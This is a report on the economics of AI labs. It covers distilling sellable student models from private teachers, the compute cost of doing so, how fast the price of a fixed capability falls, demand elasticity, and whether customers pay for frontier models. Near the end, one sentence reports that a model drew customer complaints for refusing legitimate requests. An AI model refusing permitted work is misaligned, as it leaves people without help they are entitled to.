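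A lab that keeps a strong model for its own research meets the second condition, because it needs the teacher anyway and the product only has to cover the additional cost of the student. The first condition is harder to judge, because developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text. Google's Gemma 3 suggests that distillation can remain attractive even then. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google pretrained the 12-billion-parameter version by distillation on 12 trillion tokens, or a thousand per parameter. But Google's choice isn't a controlled comparison, and the formula comes from models trained on at most 512 billion tokens. The formula also doesn't cover the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

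Distillation can improve a student model's reasoning without improving its factual recall. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained students of 1 billion parameters with teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion. When a student was trained from scratch, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. They then trained students that had already seen 4 trillion tokens on another 60 billion. Distillation still improved reasoning, but it did not beat ordinary training on factual recall at any setting.

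This is because the teacher was usually confident about the next step in a calculation but much less confident about the next word of ordinary web text. The student had already learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those it was least confident about. Most of the facts the student still had to learn were therefore in the low-confidence group, where distillation pushed it towards the right answer only about half as hard as ordinary training did.

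He and colleagues largely fixed the loss of factual recall by having the student copy the teacher only where the teacher was confident and learn from the original text everywhere else. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, average reasoning scores were 71% higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was one percentage point lower. After the usual final stages of training, the reasoning advantage was still 32% and the loss in recall had disappeared. At least in models this small, the forgetting thus comes more from the standard method than from distillation in general.

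Small students can also struggle to learn from long reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which they learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a few long ones. Even a correct solution can be useless to a student that cannot follow it, so *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing in advance whether a solution suits a particular student, by showing the student part of it and counting how often it can finish correctly.

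Students sometimes outperform their teachers. In *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a student whose training concentrated on the tokens most important for reasoning beat its teacher in four cases, by up to 20.3%. Results like this show that a student can do very well on the tasks it trained for, but not that it is as good as the teacher at everything else. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises researchers for assuming that a student with the same headline score has kept the teacher's ability, when most studies don't report what was lost. A lab could therefore sell a student that matches its internal model on public benchmarks and still have a private advantage in work the benchmarks don't cover.

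### What a student costs and when it pays

Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it takes roughly 2N per token. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token, and in many large models they are only some of the total. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes one such model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 17 billion per token. It needs enough memory for all 400 billion, but the arithmetic for each token depends on the 17 billion.

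Suppose a lab has a teacher with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. It wants to train a student with 30 billion active parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on 10 trillion tokens. Assume a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 390 trillion operations a second, the speed Meta reported for its largest Llama 4 training run.

| Item | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
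| Training the teacher | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | $77 million |
| Running the teacher over the student's training text | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | $8.5 million |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | $2.6 million |
| Serving a million tokens with the teacher | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | $0.85 |
| Serving a million tokens with the student | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | $0.09 |

The student costs about $11 million, a seventh of what the lab has already spent on the teacher. Three-quarters of the $11 million is spent on running the teacher. Serving a million tokens with the student instead of the teacher saves $0.77, so the student pays for itself after about 14 trillion tokens, or two weeks for a service that handles a trillion tokens a day.

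Chip prices and the teacher's size cancel out of this calculation. Suppose the teacher has N_T active parameters and the student has a tenth as many. If the student learns from D_S tokens, the teacher's work takes 2N_T·D_S operations and the student's own training takes 0.6N_T·D_S. Serving the student instead of the teacher saves 1.8N_T operations per token, so the student breaks even after serving about 1.4 times as many tokens as it learned from (2.6 / 1.8).

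In practice the student would probably break even sooner. Chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train models, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. If they worked at a fifth of the training speed, the saving would be $3.85 per million tokens and the student would break even after about 3 trillion tokens. But the example leaves out failed attempts, reinforcement learning, safety testing and salaries. If these made the student ten times as expensive, it would need about 29 trillion tokens to break even at the slower speed, which would take only about a month at a trillion tokens a day.

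A lab can avoid most of the $8.5 million by recording the teacher's probabilities during the teacher's own training. If it already has a small model to improve, it can instead train that model on solutions the teacher writes. This would cost about $430,000 if the teacher wrote 100 billion tokens at the slower speed and the student trained on the quarter that passed checking.

A lab gets the full saving only if the student does the same job with a similar number of tokens. A student that needed ten times as many, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, would cost as much to run as the teacher. If both models need a trillion tokens a day for the same work, then at the slower speed the lab would need about 89,000 chips to run the teacher and 8,900 to run the student.

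### Large models used mainly as teachers

Many people outside the labs assume that labs already distill the models they sell from stronger ones they keep private. *Why AI labs offer so many different models* (Goedecke, 2025) describes each lab as training one huge base model that it never releases and distilling its products from it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes an interviewee who expects labs to withhold the base model because it is uneconomical to serve and because releasing it "risks distillation", and then to "distill it themselves to their cheaper models". Both accounts are informed guesses, since Goedecke, who builds AI products at GitHub, works from public sources, and the interviewee was a PhD student, not someone at a frontier lab.

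Meta provides the clearest confirmed case. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, and called it "our most powerful yet to serve as a teacher". Meta trained the smaller Maverick model alongside Behemoth. Most of the probabilities Maverick learned from were produced during Behemoth's own training, so they took little extra computation, and Meta ran Behemoth separately only for new data. Meta reported that this method substantially improved quality, but that is its own assessment, and The Decoder notes that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick, not the public one, on a popular chatbot leaderboard.

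Meta originally planned to release Behemoth, though. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta planned to launch it in April, then postponed the launch to June and again to the autumn. Analytics India Magazine later reported that staff had stopped testing the model after Meta set up its superintelligence lab, and that a release looked unlikely. Insiders reportedly worried that Behemoth would not live up to Meta's public claims. If so, Meta withheld the model because it was disappointing. Behemoth shows that a company can distil a product from an unreleased model, but it is poor evidence that a company would keep the stronger model private to protect an advantage.

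Claude 3.5 Opus would be better evidence if the report about it were true. Patel and colleagues reported in SemiAnalysis in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training this large model and that it performed well. They said Anthropic chose not to release it and instead used it to generate training data and grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their account, customers got a much better Sonnet at about the same cost to serve, so there was little point in selling an expensive Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeated the claim but relied on the SemiAnalysis article, so it adds no independent support.

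Anthropic has said otherwise. Willison (2024) quotes a November 2024 Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson called the removal of Opus from the company's website a marketing decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release the model at that time but would not give a date. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

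The report is still unconfirmed, and Amodei's flat denial should outweigh it, because he is in a position to know and the article doesn't name its sources. However, he dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the first version, released in June 2024, while Patel and colleagues were writing about the updated version released that October. Amodei's wording seems broad enough to cover both, but he didn't address the update separately.

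Google has been more open about distillation. In 2024, Google's *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* stated that the company had trained the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation from Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it sold both models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, later told the Latent Space podcast that a company doesn't have to choose between large and small models, because it needs the frontier model to make a good small one.

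### What labs disclosed in 2026

Labs said little in 2026 about how they made particular products. He and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, cite a 2026 report from Meta Superintelligence Labs as an example of a frontier lab using finished models as teachers. This confirms that Meta currently uses the practice, but doesn't show how much the teacher model contributes to a product.

Google has sometimes released smaller models before a larger one. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports that in July the company launched Gemini 3.6 Flash and two other low-cost models while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Google promised to release 3.5 Pro once it was ready, so this was an ordinary delay. The smaller models were also close in capability to Google's earlier large ones. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives that model, released in May, a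 score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 156 for a larger model Google had released three months earlier. It is unclear whether Google used an unfinished version of 3.5 Pro as a teacher for any of the Flash models.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 on eight of thirteen benchmarks chosen by Anthropic while costing about half as much. Anthropic says in the system card that it trained Opus 5 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", but doesn't name them. Mythos 5 may have been one of them, but the same phrase could describe the training of almost any recent model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic kept the model's size, architecture and training methods secret.

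Whether or not Opus 5 was distilled from a stronger model, it closely resembles what a lab would hope to get from distillation. Anthropic judged it comparable to the restricted Mythos 5 at AI research. It was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, so distillation may not explain the gap.

A student this good makes it easier to earn money without selling the teacher, but it also gives the public most of the teacher's abilities. Within seven weeks of launching Mythos 5, Anthropic was selling a cheaper model that was about as good at AI research, though by then its staff were already using Model 2. If students can perform nearly as well as their teachers, a lab that wants to stay well ahead of its own products has to keep training new teachers or deliberately sell students weaker than it could make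 them.

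## How fast does an older model lose its price?

A lab that sells a trailing model can charge only what that level of ability is worth when the model goes on sale. The usual measure is the fixed-capability price, the lowest market price for a given level of performance on a given date. To track it, researchers pick a benchmark and a score, such as the score GPT-4 got when it was new, and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. They repeat this for later dates and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. If the factor is ten, an ability that costs $10 this January will cost $1 next January.

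Published estimates of this factor and its close relatives run from less than 2 to 900.

### The main estimates

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. It left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and combined input and output token prices in a ratio of three to one. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of achieving GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted line for that score falls 40-fold a year.

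*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, it multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. This method can include reasoning models because it counts the extra tokens their long working uses. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). The cost of a given score on a competition mathematics test fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on only 13 data points and the interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

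*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. The paper used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface.

The figures from 2026 are lower. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the decline at "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year and backs away from its earlier study, partly because that study ignored reasoning models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, with no clear trend for flagships.

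Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a hedonic index, which estimates how much of a product's price reflects its quality and then tracks the price of constant quality. Based on 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms). When Zhu followed the same models over time, their prices fell only 7% a year. The whole decline in the index came from better models going on sale.

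| Source | What it follows | Yearly factor of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Cheapest model at a fixed score, per token | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest GPT-4-class model, per token | About 32 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, best-value models | 5.3 (science), 11.7 (mathematics) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a fixed capability, rough judgement | 5 to 10 |
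| Du | List prices within a tier | 1.9 (economy), 1.6 (mid-tier) |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted posted prices | 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |

### Why the estimates disagree

How much GPT-4's price has fallen depends heavily on the benchmark used to find an equivalent model. By the end of July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release, the cheapest model that matched its 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $2.19 per million tokens in Epoch AI's data, 17 times less than GPT-4 at launch. The cheapest model that matched its 67% on HumanEval, a coding test, cost $0.10 per million tokens, 375 times less than GPT-4 at launch. GPT-4 scored only 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gets 25%, so a small model could match it by scoring slightly above chance. Getting 86% on MMLU requires a lot of factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store.

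Prices also fall fastest for abilities that have only just appeared. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands, the price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. They suggest that distillation may benefit the stronger models more. Prices for the weakest models also probably had little room left to fall, since those models were already small and cheap by 2024. Whatever the cause, a lab selling a model a few months behind the frontier is in the part of the market where prices fall most steeply.

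The highest and lowest estimates also track different products, since a fixed-capability price follows the cheapest model at a given capability, while Zhu's index covers all the models on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score on an index of benchmarks, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers care about, or customers will pay more for a familiar supplier. In both cases, the price of an established lab's older model should fall more slowly than that of the cheapest equivalent.

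Some of the measured decline may not be real. Labs can train towards popular benchmarks, and a small model trained on the test questions looks cheap for its apparent capability. Epoch AI now considers its 2025 figures unusually vulnerable to this. Zhu tested for it by removing six possibly contaminated anchors, the reference points that keep the capability scale consistent over time. The ranking of the models barely changed, but under two of the statistical treatments the yearly decline shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 on a log scale, about as large as the main estimate.

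### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

A customer's bill for a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the bill can rise while the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, so the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. They found that the cost of matching the record score on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell.

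The cost of a task can also fall while token prices rise. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about 3-fold in those eight months, according to Epoch AI, or about 5-fold a year.

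Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. If it has not, customers have been getting cheaper tokens and spending them on longer answers, and a seller's income per job has held up better than its list prices. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants to charge companies for completed work instead of for tokens. OpenAI would then keep the saving whenever a model learned to do the same job with fewer tokens, at least until a rival lowered its price per job.

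### Why prices fall, and which causes hurt the seller

A model's price can fall because it costs less to supply or because the seller accepts a thinner margin. Better chips lower the cost of each operation, and smaller models, including distilled ones, need fewer operations per token. Serving software also lowers costs through techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time.

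Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by comparing all models with open-weight ones. Anyone with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near its cost. They treated the decline in open-weight prices as technical progress, divided out the improvement in chips, and attributed the extra decline among all models to competition. On their figures, the yearly factors multiply as follows:

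- Science: 1.43 (chips) × 3.22 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3
- Mathematics: 1.43 (chips) × 3.28 (algorithms) × 2.49 (competition) ≈ 11.7

"Algorithms" covers everything technical apart from the chips, including smaller models, better training data and serving software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure for chips, about 1.3, and notes that the estimate for algorithms is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient. The competition factor is much less certain because it comes from dividing one noisy trend by another. One middle band of science scores gives it some support, since prices of closed models dropped suddenly there and prices of open-weight models did not.

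When a chip produces four times as many tokens per hour, the cost per token falls 4-fold. If the price per token also falls 4-fold, the seller's percentage margin stays the same, and the chip earns as much per hour as before as long as customers want the extra tokens. Such a price fall does the seller little harm. A price fall caused by competition hurts the seller because the chip earns less for the same work.

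Competition seems to have become more important in 2026. OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. Woolf (*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026) points out that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. DeepSeek had cut that model's price by 75% in May. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026).

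OpenAI may have found a much cheaper way to run Luna in those five weeks, but chips cannot have improved that much. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that over the full year, chips became more expensive to rent while tokens became cheaper. Labs with long contracts don't pay the current rent, so their margins may have suffered less than these prices suggest. Still, cheaper hardware can't be the main explanation for the price cuts of 2026.

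### What a lag costs

Let p0 be the price that a level of ability commands when it first goes on sale, d the yearly factor of decline, and L the lag in years. The price after the lag is

p(L) = p0 × d^(−L)

If prices fall tenfold each year, a seller can charge 10^(−0.5), or about 32%, of the original price for a model six months behind. The table shows the percentage left at several rates of decline. The public waited fifteen weeks for a model about as good as Mythos Preview.

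| Yearly factor of decline | After 15 weeks | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| 3 | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 63% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% | 10% |
| 50 | 32% | 14% | 2% |

For a well-known lab's older model, a price drop by a factor of 3 to 10 seems the most reasonable guess. Recent estimates for the cheapest equivalent model are mostly between 5 and 10, and a well-known lab's prices should fall somewhat more slowly. The 50-fold row depends on older data that Epoch AI itself no longer trusts much. The 1.7-fold row covers a period that ended before the steep price falls of autumn 2026.

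The formula assumes that rivals already sell equal ability. The price starts falling when somebody first offers that ability to customers, which may be long after a lab's staff began using it. If no rival had matched Anthropic's model by June 2026, Anthropic lost fifteen weeks of sales by waiting but could still charge as much on the first day. If a rival had released an equally good model in February, the price would already have dropped by a quarter to a half when Anthropic began selling. How soon rivals catch up therefore matters at least as much as d.

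Profit depends on costs as well. Suppose a model costs c0 per token to serve at launch and the cost falls by a yearly factor s. The seller breaks even at a lag of

L* = ln(p0 / c0) / ln(d / s)

as long as d is larger than s. Suppose the launch cost is 40% of the launch price and prices fall tenfold a year. A lab that keeps selling the same old model gains mainly from better chips, so s is about 1.3 and the profit disappears after five and a half months. A lab that replaces the old model with ever smaller students of equal ability also gains from better algorithms. Its s is about 4, and it breaks even after a year. If prices fall only threefold a year, the old model stays profitable for about thirteen months and the student's margin grows.

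The 40% is an assumption, and better serving software would also help the old model a little. But the comparison gives a lab that wants to hold back its best system a strong reason to sell a new, small model instead of last year's flagship.

### Does volume make up for price?

Customers use a model more when its price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −1, a price cut raises quantity just enough to keep revenue constant. A cut raises revenue if the elasticity is below −1, such as −1.5, and lowers it if the elasticity is between −1 and 0.

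Demirer and colleagues produced the most careful estimate of how price affects the use of AI models. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, and measured how daily use changed when one host's price moved relative to the others. Comparing different models would be misleading, because better models are both more expensive and more popular. The elasticity was −0.55 with no allowance for differences between models, and −1.11 with full controls. The standard error of the second estimate was 0.22, so the true figure could be on either side of −1.

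The researchers conclude that demand across the whole market must be substantially less elastic than even the −1.11 estimate implies. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, which counts towards the estimate even if nobody uses more AI. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheap hosts automatically. A lab that lowers an old model's price only because everyone else has lowered theirs gains no advantage over its rivals, so it gets the smaller, market-wide response.

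Suppose the price has fallen to 32% of its original level. With an elasticity of −1.11, the lab sells 3.6 times as many tokens and takes in 14% more revenue. With an illustrative market elasticity of −0.5, it sells 1.8 times as many and takes in 56% of the original revenue. The 14% gain is less attractive because serving 3.6 times as many tokens takes 3.6 times as many chips away from research, unless the model now needs less compute per token.

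Other figures don't settle the question. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison has the problem that Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid, so it probably understates the effect of price. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% from October to November while spending rose 8%. If the lower price caused all the extra use, the elasticity would be about −1.2. But spending had grown 40% the month before, so demand was rising quickly for other reasons and much of the extra use would probably have happened anyway.

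That growth may be a lab's best chance of maintaining revenue from a trailing model. Demirer and colleagues estimated how customers react to price changes within days, and they accept that years of falling prices could have a much larger effect as firms find new uses for AI. If an older model loses two-thirds of its price each year, the lab could keep its revenue from that model constant by tripling the number of tokens it sells each year. If the market also tripled each year, the lab would only need to keep its share, though that is hard with an older model.

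### What labs actually charge for old models

The formula describes the price of equal ability elsewhere, but labs rarely cut the prices of their old models to match. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were offered. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a proprietary model in their data.

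Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how far a model's price can differ from the market price of its ability. In June 2024 it cost $6.00 per million tokens on Epoch AI's weighting. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the June model and cost $0.18. A tenfold yearly decline would have lowered the price of that ability only to about $1.40 by then. Yet Anthropic had charged the same $6.00 for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. When it released the next version in February, use of the old one fell almost as fast as use of the new one rose, even though the old one's price had not dropped.

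The formula is more accurate for GPT-4. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the cost of GPT-4-class capability fell by around 90% in the first 16 months, which implies that it fell by a factor of 10^(12/16), or 5.6, per year. OpenAI's own prices fell by a similar amount, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o costing $4.38, 88% less than GPT-4 at launch. OpenAI made most of that reduction by releasing cheaper models.

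An old model stops earning money when it is retired. By December 2025, the labs and hosts on OpenRouter had withdrawn fewer models than Demirer and colleagues expected. But by September 2026, Cawley (2026) was reporting in *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* that companies drop old models quickly. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some old models became more expensive, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. An increase with that cause is not evidence about demand, and a price series that includes it will understate how fast an old model loses value.

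The average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by September, according to data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Roytburg. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models, so the average overstates how much the price of any one ability fell. Flagship list prices were steadier. OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

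In 2025 the average price on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the price of any given ability fell sharply. Customers were moving to better models that cost about as much as the old ones had. A lab that kept its best model private could keep its prices steady only if each new model it sold improved enough on the last to justify the old price.

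## Do customers insist on the best model available?

Interconnects argues that people who rely on coding agents "will always pay more for the best" because they can see how much more work they get done. The essay's author would pay $2,000 a month for the tools available at the time. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and one error in a program can take up hours of an engineer's time. It can also do jobs that weaker models cannot, and those jobs have no cheaper alternative.

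The opposing view is that buyers choose by price once a model is good enough for the task. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) quotes Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic: "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier." Clements added that the period when customers tended to choose only frontier models "was not a durable era". Interconnects similarly expects that, outside coding, many companies will find a model that does one narrow task well enough and keep it because setting up a new one is expensive. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much paid work resembles coding.

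### When a better model is worth its price

Let V be the value of a successful result, s the model's success rate and c the price of one attempt. The buyer's expected gain is

gain = V × s − c

A better model (1) beats a cheaper one (2) when

V × (s₁ − s₂) > c₁ − c₂

If a wrong answer does damage, the buyer can add the cost of that damage to V, because each extra success also avoids a failure.

Two models on sale in July 2026 provide an example. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, cost $1.40 and $4.40 for the same amounts. The table's token counts, values and success rates are invented for illustration.

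| | Sorting a customer's email | Fixing a software bug |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | 1,000 and 100 | 2 million and 50,000 |
| Value of a success | $0.10 | $300 |
| Success rate, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 | 99% and 97% | 80% and 60% |
| Price, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 | $0.015 and $0.002 | $22.50 and $3.02 |
| Expected gain, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 | $0.084 and $0.095 | $217.50 and $176.98 |
| Value above which Fable 5 is the better buy | $0.66 | $97 |

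The cheaper model is the better buy for the email, because Fable 5's higher success rate is worth a fifth of a cent and costs an extra 1.3 cents. For the bug, the higher success rate is worth $60 and costs an extra $19.48, so Fable 5 is the better buy.

The table assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. This is about right for this pair, since Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost 7.9 times as much to run with Fable 5 as with GLM-5.2, close to the ratio for the bug. It's less accurate for Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's tokens cost 70% less than Fable 5's, but the same tests cost only 57% less to run. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the price per token is almost no guide to the cost of a task, since repeated attempts and failures matter much more.

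A buyer who can check results cheaply has a third option. Suppose GLM-5.2 tries every bug first, automatic tests catch its failures, and Fable 5 then tries the remaining 40% and fixes half of them. The overall success rate is still 80%, but the average price falls from $22.50 to $12.02 a bug. The expected gain rises to about $228, better than with either model alone. This buyer can still insist on access to the best model while spending $9 a bug on it, 60% less than before.

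### Where the tokens and the money go

Cheap models process a large share of tokens but bring in a much smaller share of the money. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' software to many labs' models. The Vercel rows below come from its reports *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and, for May, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Taboga estimated the OpenRouter share. The last two rows come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses data from American businesses.

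| Models | Data | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic models | Vercel, July 2026 | 30% | 65% |
| Models from four open-weight labs | Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| All DeepSeek models | Vercel, May 2026 | 17% | About 1% |
| Closed models from four US labs | OpenRouter, July 2026 | 23% | – |
| Fable 5, as a share of Anthropic's total | Ramp, summer 2026 | 6% | 11.4% |
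| GPT-5.6 Sol, as a share of OpenAI's total | Ramp, summer 2026 | 25% | 23% |

On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight labs processed more tokens than Anthropic but earned about an eighth as much. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Vercel values every request at list price, so these figures exclude any discounts that large customers negotiate.

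According to Vercel, buyers first work out what a task requires, then choose by price among the models that can do it. The open-weight labs' share of spending supports this. It stayed below 4% from April to June, even as their share of tokens nearly tripled to 29%. It then more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which can do long agentic work and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Cheap models took little money from the leading labs until some became good enough for expensive tasks.

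Token shares on OpenRouter have changed more sharply. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their volume still nearly tripled in those six months, because total use of OpenRouter grew almost eightfold. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that about 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter's leading models went to models below the state of the art. Six models accounted for 80% of the volume in one week of August. They offered about 77% of the frontier's quality at a fortieth of Fable 5's price.

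OpenRouter's data doesn't cover customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and these customers probably include many of the largest buyers of frontier models. Shares of gateway traffic can also change quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, up from 28% two months earlier. These figures don't show that labs lost revenue on a similar scale.

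### Fable 5 against cheaper Claude models

Customers could buy Fable 5, the best model on the market, or a weaker model from the same lab at half the price, and most chose the weaker one. Hammond reports that Fable 5's share of business spending on Anthropic levelled off at about 11% more than two months after release, by which time Opus 5 had already overtaken it.

Willison (2026) quotes Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%, Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3% and Fable 5 for 8.0%. The ten models he lists add up to only 63% of spending. About 30% of that 63% went to models Anthropic had already replaced, such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, excluding Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 replaced on 24 July. Most of Anthropic's identified revenue that month therefore came from models clearly weaker than its best.

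Fable 5 is only one model, and its launch was unusual, so it is too little evidence for Ramp's conclusion that there is an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and Ramp's own economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that data-retention rules had also discouraged customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic updated Fable in September after complaints about its cost, its data sharing and its refusals of legitimate requests. Some customers may have wanted the best model but found this version inconvenient.

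Demand also looks stronger in data from Vercel (2026). Within four days of Fable 5's release in June, its request volume reached 22% of Opus 4.8's. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway and about a fifth of spending on Anthropic models there. Ramp's figures cover a broader group of businesses than Vercel's, although the firms in its token data are somewhat more technical than average.

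The low share for Fable 5 is also weaker evidence of demand for trailing models after Opus 5 appeared. *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, Opus 5 came close to Fable 5, so customers who buy Opus 5 are accepting a model that is only slightly weaker. The July spending on Opus 4.8 and older models is better evidence of demand for models that are well behind.

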